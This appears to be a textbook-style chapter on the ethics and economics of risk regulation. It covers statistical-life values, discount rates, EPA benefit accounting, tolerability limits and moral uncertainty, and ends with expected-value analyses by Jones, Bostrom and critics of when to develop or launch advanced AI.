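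The precautionary principle can't always settle a decision. There are scientific grounds for worrying about both nuclear waste and coal smoke, and the evidence against coal is stronger. Officials who took precautions only against unproven dangers might replace a small uncertain risk with a large familiar one. To avoid this, they have to estimate the harm from each option as well as they can and compare the results. If they ban a solvent on suspicion, for example, they should ask what factories will use instead, and should not demand stronger evidence against the substitute than they did against the solvent.

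## How values are set in practice and who should set them

An official who is thinking of banning a solvent has to compare the cancers that a ban would prevent with its costs and any harm from the substitute. Government agencies usually make such comparisons in money, so they need two values that toxicology doesn't supply. One is a price for a small risk of death. The other is a rate for discounting later benefits, because the costs often come now and the benefits decades later.

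### The value of a statistical life

The *value of a statistical life* is the money people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people will pay $10 on average to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 of them would together pay $1 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Economists estimate the real figure from the jobs people choose, their spending on safer cars and bicycle helmets, and surveys.

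The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department updates the figure for inflation and rising incomes. Other agencies use these values too. *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024), addressed to economists at the Department of Homeland Security, reports that their department was using $12.5 million, in 2022 dollars.

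A value of $14.2 million means the average person would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. It doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for $14.2 million. Suppose Design A costs $10,000 less to build than Design B, but Design B avoids 0.0005 expected deaths. Avoiding those deaths is worth $7,100 at the official value, so an analyst who counts nothing else will recommend A. If the value were above $20 million, the same analyst would recommend B.

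Surveys and wage data don't settle whose willingness to pay should count. Rich people will usually pay more than poor people to avoid the same danger, but US agencies generally apply one average to everyone, which is a decision about equality. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice those of adults, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A cot safety rule that costs $20 million for each child it saves would have passed a cost-benefit test before the withdrawal but would fail one now, although the withdrawal didn't change how dangerous cots are.

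The answer also depends on whether economists ask the neighbours of a plant how much they would pay to get rid of a danger or how much they would want before they agreed to it. People usually name a larger sum in answer to the second question, partly because their income doesn't limit it. Asking what they would pay assumes that the company has a right to endanger them unless they pay it to stop. If everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks, as Hansson argues, it makes more sense to ask what they would want in return.

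Some critics object to putting any price on risks. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, describes a "fallacy of pricing": inferring that we must price risks because we have to weigh them against benefits. Parents who let a child cycle to school, for example, have weighed the risk without pricing it. But an agency makes hundreds of such decisions, and each implies a price whether or not anyone calculates it. If it rejects a measure that would save one expected life for $5 million and adopts another that costs $50 million per expected life saved, it should at least be able to explain the difference.

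### Discounting

Analysts reduce the value of later benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. If a benefit of size B arrives in t years and the yearly discount rate is r, its value today is B/(1 + r)ᵗ. Over 30 years, the choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 million in 30 years | Deaths in 30 years that count as much as one death today |
|---|---|---|
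| 2% | $55 million | 1.8 |
| 3% | $41 million | 2.4 |
| 7% | $13 million | 7.6 |

Future sums of money are discounted partly because money can be invested. At 3%, $41 million grows to about $100 million in 30 years, so it would be wasteful to spend $60 million today on a benefit worth $100 million then. Future people will probably also be richer, in which case an extra dollar will do them less good.

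The right-hand column is harder to accept. It comes from converting deaths into dollars and then discounting the dollars, so even at a 1% annual discount rate, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A defender can say that this doesn't treat later lives as less important, because a government that saves money today can invest it and save more lives later. That is a good reply if the government does invest the money, but it is much weaker for nuclear waste, since nobody can manage a fund for people who will live in a thousand years.

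In Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies which discount rates to use. In an appendix to the 2023 revision, OMB (2023) started from the government's ten-year borrowing rate after inflation, which averaged 1.7% from 1993 to 2022. It then added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation, giving 2%. For the distant future the rate falls in steps, reaching 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, because future interest rates are uncertain. To see why uncertainty lowers the rate, suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A dollar in 200 years is then worth either 13.7 cents or 0.3 cents today. The average is 7 cents, which corresponds to a rate of only about 1.3%.

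This is careful work, but it assumes that the interest rate on government bonds should decide how much the future counts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, criticized an earlier draft of the revision, arguing that using market rates makes an ethical question look like a scientific one. That seems right, because bond yields reflect trades among people alive today and leave out people not yet born.

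### Changing the rules

Under the original Circular A-4 of 2003, agencies were to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflected how people trade present for future consumption, and the higher one the return on private investment. The revision of November 2023 replaced 3% with 2% and, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes, dropped 7%. It also let agencies give extra weight to the gains and losses of poorer people (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Under the recommended formula, a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for somebody with half the income. Agencies still had to publish the unweighted totals.

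The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which President Trump signed on 31 January, ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February.

A rule that costs $50 million now and brings benefits of $100 million in 30 years comes out $5 million ahead under the 2023 circular. Under the 2003 circular, it loses $9 million at a 3% discount rate and $37 million at 7%. An agency that decided by these totals would have issued the rule in 2024 and dropped it in 2025, even though nobody had learned anything new about the danger in between.

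Interest rates had fallen since 2003, so OMB's move from 3% to 2% reflected new evidence as well as any change in values. But the 2025 order cites no evidence about interest rates, and its stated purpose is to reduce the burden of regulation. Agencies then had to adjust their calculations. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff to use a different discount rate in a program that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air.

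Publishing the result at several discount rates is a sensible precaution. Some of the outside reviewers OMB consulted about its draft asked for this. The Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis (2024) quotes one of them, the law professor Cary Coglianese, who warned that a single rate would give a false sense of precision. If the $50 million rule passes at 2% and fails at 3%, officials should know that their decision about the chemical also depends on how much weight they give the future.

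### Cleaner air without a price

Early in 2026, news outlets correctly reported that the EPA had stopped putting a money value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. In its economic analysis of new limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) states that it is "no longer monetizing benefits" from reductions in ozone and fine particles (soot and similar dust small enough to enter the lungs). The agency will still estimate the tons of pollution. The turbine analysis describes the illnesses in words but doesn't estimate how many people will fall ill or die. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that this does not mean the agency has stopped considering or valuing health, and the EPA said it would resume monetizing the benefits once its models were good enough.

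The agency cites uncertainty. It argues that single dollar figures gave the public false confidence, that the effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and that an average benefit per ton of pollution ignores how many people live downwind. These difficulties are real, but Resources for the Future answers that the EPA had published ranges and alternative calculations for decades, and that the agency's scientific reviewers found no threshold below which fine particles are harmless. It adds that the EPA still counts costs, which are also uncertain.

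This last point seems decisive. Uncertainty about a benefit is a good reason to publish a wide range, but leaving the benefit out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero. The EPA required more confidence to count a benefit than to count a cost, which is a choice about which errors matter more, of the kind Rudner and Douglas describe.

It is less clear whether the omission reversed the verdict on turbines. Excluding health effects, the rule saves $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate, and $6 million to $27.5 million at 7%. Most of the savings come from fuel, because the rule allows large, efficient turbines that emit more nitrogen oxides. Total emissions up to 2032 fall by about 765 tons if power companies build two of these turbines every five years, but rise by about 220 tons if they build four. The EPA counted 30 years of fuel savings for each turbine but listed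 emissions only up to 2032, so we can't tell from its figures how counting all the health effects would change the result.

The omission matters more when agencies compare this rule with a stricter one. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, the Biden administration had recommended an additional pollution control for all such turbines, but the final rule requires it only for large ones in heavy use. A 2024 analysis estimated the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to the news report *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. In the new kind of analysis, benefits like these no longer offset any of the cost.

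With larger rules, it is clearer that the choice of which effects to count can change the recommendation. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the repeal will also increase ordinary air pollution, and that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice what the EPA expects the repeal to save. The institute has criticised the EPA's new method, which may be a reason to discount its estimate, but even half of the lost benefits would exceed the savings. Analysts who agree on how much pollution there will be will therefore recommend the repeal if they leave out health, and recommend keeping the limits if they include it.

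So the recommendation can change while the science stays the same. Agencies don't always follow the recommendation, because the law often forbids them to base a standard on costs and benefits. But officials still cite the cost and benefit totals to defend their decisions in public. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it announced in a press release up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

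### Tolerable, accepted and acceptable

Some regulators avoid pricing every risk by setting a *tolerability limit*, a probability of harm above which they treat a risk as unacceptable whatever its benefits. AI companies have published risk limits of their own, but the best-known example comes from British nuclear power. After a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992). It gave these yearly chances of death for one person:

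| Yearly chance of death | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that is tolerable for a worker |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that is tolerable for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The stricter level for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, with little need for further action |

Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A measure that costs $20 million for each expected death avoided would fail an ordinary American cost-benefit test, which values that benefit at $14.2 million. A British operator would probably have to adopt it, because a cost 1.4 times the benefit would hardly count as grossly disproportionate.

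In 2001 the executive added a limit for large accidents, under which one that kills fifty people or more is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If our company's plant runs for 40 years, the night operator's yearly risk with Design A is 1 in 40,000. With Design B, the yearly chance that the fifty neighbours die is 1 in 4 million. Both designs pass easily. Limits like these rule out very dangerous plants, but the company can't use them to choose between two fairly safe ones. The operator's risk is still high enough that the company would have to look for affordable ways to reduce it.

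The executive chose 1 in 1,000 because it was about the most that workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. But it distinguished finding a risk acceptable from tolerating it, which means living with it for some benefit and trusting that somebody is keeping it under control. Hansson distinguishes risks that people accept from risks that are acceptable. He reports that proposals for a risk of death too low to worry about are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and rarely above 1 in 10,000. He thinks these are levels at which people do accept risks, not scientific findings about what they should accept. A miner may accept a dangerous job because there is no other work or because the company has hidden the danger, but neither reason makes the danger acceptable.

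Low limits are also hard to enforce. Hansson estimates that studies of human populations can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more in a disease. Around 10% of people die of a common disease such as lung cancer or heart disease, so a chemical could kill one exposed person in a hundred without anyone noticing. That risk is a hundred to ten thousand times the level most people would regard as acceptable. Regulators therefore have to rely on safety factors to stay below a limit of 1 in 100,000.

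### Reading values from behaviour

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to discover how much risk society finds acceptable by looking at what it already accepts. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in 1969, he assumed that society had reached a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error. He estimated the chance of death per hour of each activity and compared it with the activity's benefit in dollars.

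Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, as from involuntary ones, such as the supply of electricity. He also found that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They seemed to judge voluntary risks against the chance of dying from disease, which is about one in a million per hour.

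When Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975, they found that the results depended heavily on how one handled the figures, so an engineer could not rely on his graph to look up the acceptable risk of a new technology. Even perfect data would only show which risks people accept, such as asbestos in 1969, given what they know, what they can afford and what others impose on them.

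The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people instead. In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), 76 people, mostly members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. They judged how risky and beneficial each one was, and how much safer it would have to be to be acceptable. They also rated each one on nine other features, including whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how much they dread it.

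Most participants thought that most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance. They agreed with him that people should tolerate more risk when the benefit is greater and when the activity is voluntary, but control, familiarity and knowledge mattered in much the same way. So the gap that Starr attributed to voluntariness may partly reflect these other features.

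In related work, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths much more closely than the members' did. The members expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an average year than any of the other 29, but they were worried about a disastrous year. Telling them that reactors kill few people in a normal year would not have changed their minds, because they already believed it.

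Questionnaires have their own weaknesses. A few dozen civic-minded people from one town don't represent a country, and they can say that everything should be safer without having to give anything up for it. Psychologists can also use questionnaires to find out which features of a risk people care about, but not which ones they ought to care about. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, thinks that voluntariness and the distribution of risks are clearly legitimate concerns, but that it may be irrational to care whether a risk is familiar, nearby or visible.

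### Experts or the public

Sunstein has made the best-known case for giving cost-benefit analysis a larger role. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and that when they are frightened they give little thought to its probability. Politicians then spend heavily on whichever danger was last in the news. A cost-benefit analysis makes officials look at all the consequences, including the side effects of the remedy. A government that spends $100 million to prevent one death that frightens people could have prevented seven others at $14.2 million each. Sunstein thinks officials may depart from the result of the analysis, for example because the costs would fall on poor people, but should say why.

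This is a strong argument against panic, but it is less convincing when the public disagrees with experts about something other than the facts. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, examine two psychological accounts of why people fear what experts think is safe. One is that the fears are errors caused by our limited reasoning, and the other is that they express people's basic values. An official who accepts the first account will want to correct people's fears, while one who accepts the second has a reason to listen to the public.

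Each account is probably true of some fears. A simple test is to give people the figures and see whether they still object. The League members would have passed it for normal years. But the test is imperfect because values also influence which figures people believe. Someone who distrusts the nuclear industry, for example, may not believe its estimate for a disastrous year.

The US National Research Council took a different approach in *Understanding Risk* (1996). Its 1983 report had distinguished assessing risks from managing them. *Understanding Risk* found that agencies often failed because they had analysed the wrong problem. It recommended that the people affected take part from the start, helping to decide which harms to study and which options to compare, as well as responding to the finished numbers. The council described a cycle in which discussion shapes the analysis, which then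 informs further discussion. With the two plants, the neighbours might have asked at the first meeting for an estimate of injuries, or whether the company could build somewhere else, neither of which a calculation of expected deaths for A and B would cover.

Hansson calls the opposite mistake the *technocratic fallacy*, which is to infer that because scientists are the right people to say how dangerous something is, they are also the right people to decide whether it is acceptable. The inference is plainly invalid, but that doesn't show that public meetings work better. The people who attend have free time and strong opinions, and future generations can't attend. An agency also can't hold a meeting about every product it regulates, from cots to solvents.

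Sunstein and the council disagree more about procedure than principle, since both want good estimates and neither wants a formula to make the decision. A reasonable arrangement would use public deliberation to set the values that recur in thousands of decisions, such as the discount rate and the price of a small risk, and leave the individual calculations to analysts. The United States already does something like this. OMB invited public comments on its 2023 circular, and an elected president reversed it. Elections make such choices formally legitimate without ensuring that voters have considered them, and few voters can have known that they were choosing between discount rates of 2% and 7%.

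### When the moral principles are uncertain

Deliberation may also leave people unsure which moral principles to apply. Van de Poel's example is a government that has to decide on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. For simplicity, he supposes that it knows the consequences of each option. It is 30% confident in a utilitarian theory, 50% confident in a theory of social justice that gives priority to the most vulnerable, and 20% confident in a libertarian theory. The numbers below say how strongly each theory supports each option:

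| | Utilitarian (30%) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend choosing the option with the highest weighted total. They treat uncertainty about morality much like uncertainty about facts. In this case the government should order a full lockdown.

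This looks like expected utility again, with moral theories in place of possible accidents, and an example gives it some support. Suppose you are 51% confident in a theory on which one act is slightly nasty and another is merely okay, and 49% confident in a theory on which the first act is saintly and the second is terrible. If you follow the theory you find more likely, you will do the second act and run a 49% chance of doing something terrible. Most people would rather take the chance of being slightly nasty. So the stakes under each theory seem to matter, as well as how likely the theory is to be true.

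But the stakes have to be on one scale, and the theories don't supply one. A libertarian can say that no lockdown is much better than a full one, but libertarianism gives no way to compare that difference with a utilitarian's difference between two hospital policies. If we multiply all the libertarian scores by 1.5, the libertarian theory still ranks the options the same way, but the total for no lockdown rises to 32 and the government should keep the shops open. Somebody has to choose how to convert one theory's scores into another's, and that choice is a further value judgement.

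Using only each theory's ranking of the options doesn't avoid the difficulty. If an option gets three points for coming first, two for second and one for third, a partial lockdown wins. But this assumes that a step in one theory's ranking matters as much as a step in another's. Van de Poel tries six rules on the example. Two lead to a full lockdown, two to a partial one and one to no lockdown, while the last doesn't settle whether to have a full lockdown or none. Because the result depends on the rule, a government that is unsure about morality would still have to be confident about which rule to use.

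Van de Poel also objects that a weighted total can't justify a decision to the people it affects. A government that closes the schools should be able to give its reasons, and "the total was 31" is not a reason. A defender could answer that the government might explain the number by saying it isn't certain that the vulnerable should come first, but that failing them would be a grave wrong if they should. That is a good explanation, but it doesn't depend on the total or show that 31 is more accurate than 25.

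Van de Poel would have decision-makers treat the theories as sources of reasons that may all be relevant, not as rivals of which only one is true. They can imagine looking back on the decision from each possible outcome, a method he takes from Hansson, and avoid any outcome that is unacceptable under at least one credible theory. Being unsure is a reason to prefer reversible measures or to look for a new option. Van de Poel admits that the method may leave several options or none. It also requires someone to decide which theories are credible, so it needs value judgements, as weighting does, but people must state them in words.

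Suppose the company with the two designs can't decide whether to minimise expected deaths or to refuse to endanger people who haven't consented. To weight the two principles, it would have to decide how much consent counts against deaths. It could instead offer to buy the houses beyond the fence at a generous price, and build Design B if everyone freely sells and moves away. B would then be the better choice under both principles. If one family refused to sell, the company would still have to decide how much that refusal should count.

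## Expected-value calculations about advanced AI

The company can offer to buy out its neighbours because there are only a few of them. If advanced AI could kill everyone, as some researchers fear, nobody can move away from the risk. The possible benefits are also much larger than a plant's, since AI that can do most scientific work might make people far richer and cure most diseases. Several writers have tried to weigh these prospects by calculating expected utility, and AI companies have begun to set limits on the risks they will take.

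### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use an AI for as long as it likes. While it does so, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, but each year also brings a chance δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT), where e is about 2.718, and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is

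S(T) = e^(−δT).

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, ten years of use multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival. The society then switches the AI off, and the survivors keep their new level of consumption forever. Death has a utility of 0, so the society maximises expected utility by choosing the years of use, T, that give the highest S(T)·u(c), the probability of survival times the utility of consumption.

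Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile while the expected gain from growth, g·c·u′(c), is larger than the expected loss from extinction, δ·u(c). (Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption.) The condition for continuing is therefore

u(c) / [c·u′(c)] < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the average American today. A value of a statistical life of about $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, comes to $250,000 a year, and consumption per person is about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10, so the society should start. As people get richer, another dollar means less to them, so a year of life is worth more dollars. The society should stop when the left side reaches 10.

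How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by γ, the curvature of the utility function. With γ = 1, or *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility can rise without limit. If an average American life today has a utility of 6, the value of a year of life then reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth would raise it only from 6 to 7. The value of a year of life then reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%.

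| Curvature (γ) | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

At 2% a year, g/δ is only 5, which is already below 6, so the society should never start, whatever the curvature. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. People who put the risk above that have no need to argue about curvature. People who agree that it is 1% still have to decide whether to accept a 4% chance of extinction or a 33% chance, and no evidence about AI will settle that for them. (The curvature also mixes how fast money loses its value with how cautious people are, which Buchak's theory keeps apart.)

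The 1.7% isn't purely factual either, because it assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and the six comes from a price for small risks of death. If that price were $16 million per life instead of $10 million, a year of life would be worth ten years of consumption, and the society would gain nothing by starting even at a 1% risk. Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up". He wanted to show how the answer depends on the assumptions, and he doesn't say whether anyone should stop.

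### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

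How much a society should spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

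These calculations give no weight to future generations. If the society cares about just one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed effect of the money, because nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. For the United States, 8% of GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, and it is hard to imagine how researchers would use that much. The case for spending 1% is much stronger, since that spending is justified under 65% of the combinations of assumptions that Jones tried, though this share is not the probability that the spending is justified.

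### Launching AI to live longer

Wealth matters less than health in these calculations. When Jones assumes a single risk of extinction at the start, rather than a risk each year, a society with γ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite wealth, because utility has a ceiling. But if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life and extinction are measured in the same units, and extra years don't lose their value as extra dollars do.

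The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his whole calculation on this. He had spent much of his career warning about human extinction, so the result surprised many readers. His subject is *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, and he counts only the interests of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence, if it doesn't kill everyone at once, would keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching it raises life expectancy when

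(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 more years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as the present 40, it rises to 67%. So the 97% depends mostly on an assumption about medicine, and someone who expects only modest medical progress should reject most of the risks that it allows.

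Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either. But a patient can often wait for a better surgeon, so he also considers delay. If the risk of launching today is 50%, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait almost nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. Another year of research would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, and 68% of them would have survived the launch. About 1.7% of people would therefore miss out on long lives because of the extra wait, which roughly cancels the gain in safety.

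Discounting the future usually makes it better to wait longer before launching. If people care 3% less about each later year, the distant centuries count for little, and the best wait in the same example becomes about 15 years, with a risk of 23%. This can reverse if life after launch would be much better as well as longer, because people who discount the future also want the improvement sooner. Slow research makes an earlier launch better, because waiting adds little safety. However, if the initial risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, it is best never to launch.

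More detailed versions of the calculation assume that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Under many assumptions, the best plan is then to build superintelligence quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. A company or government could also decide during the pause when to release the system, doing so early if it keeps passing safety tests and waiting if it fails them.

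Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch of advanced AI than the young and healthy. A badly designed pause could drive AI development underground or turn into a permanent ban. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that could double their remaining life or kill them at once, so counting every year equally probably overstates their willingness to take risks. Allowing for this makes the best delays somewhat longer.

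### Ninety-seven per cent of people

One objection starts with a different offer, in which an AI is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The same formula applies, since Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of people who die. It favours accepting, because the average remaining life would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the AI. Hardly anyone would take this offer. Yet a 97% chance that everyone dies seems even worse, because if 97% of people were certain to die, some 250 million would still be left to have children and rebuild. According to the objection, if accepting the better offer is monstrous, accepting the worse one can't be reasonable.

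The formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the death of 97% of people, because each person has a 97% chance of dying either way. Jones's model also treats such cases the same, and he concedes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10% of the population. Taking this view seriously would lower his limits.

Bostrom has replied that the formula shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lot may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. He also said that people who care about equal outcomes could object more to the lottery, since it leaves a few with everything and the rest dead. The first reply is correct, but in making it he concedes most of what the critic wanted. The other two rely on moral differences that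 life expectancy leaves out, and if we count those, we should also count the children the survivors might have.

Bostrom did count those children in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. He recalls this argument in a footnote to the new paper. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10 billion lives in expectation. That is more than the number of people now alive, so no delay could lose that many lives among the living. The two arguments are about different questions and don't contradict each other, but anyone who wants advice has to decide which people to count.

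Even a small concern for the future makes a large difference. In the example with a 50% initial risk, people who care only about themselves should wait almost nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years, which would lower the risk to about 16%.

In the essay *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count and what to count. Häggström cares about future generations, so an analysis of his well-being that leaves them out doesn't reflect his preferences. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject even 1% and think the question mad. His main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström doesn't demand that everyone consent,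 which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should.

Bostrom told similar critics online that he wouldn't argue that morality is only about the interests of existing people. He was working out what one moral perspective implies, so that people could combine it with others. He also pointed out that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who may live in thousands of years.

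That is a fair defence of the calculation, but not of the comparison with surgery. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, and nobody else dies if it goes wrong. Here a few people would impose the risk on everyone, including those who would rather live out their 40 years. Häggström's majority could not consent for the minority either, though a vote would at least show whether people have the preferences assumed in the calculation.

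### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Expected-value calculations can give extreme results when they include future people. Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim, from a 2013 paper, that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, so for the reduction to be worth 100 million lives, the future must contain about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives. A government that followed this reasoning would let a million people die to fund a project with a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. If somebody then described a future with a thousand times as many people, the same reasoning would justify letting a million people die for a chance a thousand times smaller.

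Expected-value calculations about advanced AI can lead to the problem known as Pascal's mugging. There is no limit to how large a stake someone can describe, so even a tiny probability of it can outweigh every other consideration. Some people accept this conclusion and think our intuitions are unreliable for numbers this large. Those who reject it can answer the argument in several ways.

Analysts can put a ceiling on utility, as setting γ = 2 does for wealth. If no future could be more than 100 billion times as good as saving one life, a 1 in 100 million chance of it is worth at most 1,000 lives. But near the ceiling, another billion lives make almost no difference, which is hard to believe if each of those lives matters as much as ours. Analysts can also ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But then a regulator would ignore each of 10,000 separate risks of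 1 in 2 million, even though there is about a 1 in 200 chance that at least one leads to disaster.

It may be better to question the estimate. Nobody can show that a project lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million and doesn't raise it by the same amount, for example by speeding up a dangerous line of research. If the two effects are equally likely, the expected value is zero however large the future is. This objection rules out the most speculative projects, but it doesn't apply when there is good evidence that a measure reduces the risk. In any case, the probabilities in dispute about AI are mostly 1% or more, and Jones calculates that large sums are worth spending on safety even when counting only people alive today.

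### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which is the nearest thing to data on these larger probabilities. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster) was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

There are good reasons to distrust such figures. Rasmussen's team could at least build its estimates from the failure rates of ordinary parts. No one has an agreed list of the steps by which AI would cause extinction, or a record of how often each step occurs. Experts can sometimes make up for missing data, as weather forecasters do, but we trust forecasters because we can check thousands of their forecasts. No one has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction. The median also doubled when the wording changed, which suggests that many of the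 researchers had no firm figure in mind. A government that closes an industry owes its owners and workers a reason they can check, and they can't check someone else's hunch.

The Bayesian reply about the two plants also applies here. Under Jones's first set of assumptions, a government that lets the companies continue is acting as if the yearly risk were below about 1.7%. If the survey is poor evidence that the risk is higher than that, optimism is no better a reason to think it is lower.

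Both sides seem to be right, but about different decisions. Surveys can't distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, so a government can't use that model to decide whether to stop AI altogether. Deciding whether to spend money on safety takes much less precision. By Jones's approximation, with his other baseline figures, spending nothing is best only if the risk over the next decade is below about 0.3%, and doubting the survey doesn't have to make someone confident that the risk is that low. Rough probabilities may therefore be good enough to justify a research budget but far too rough to justify a launch at a supposed risk of 30%.

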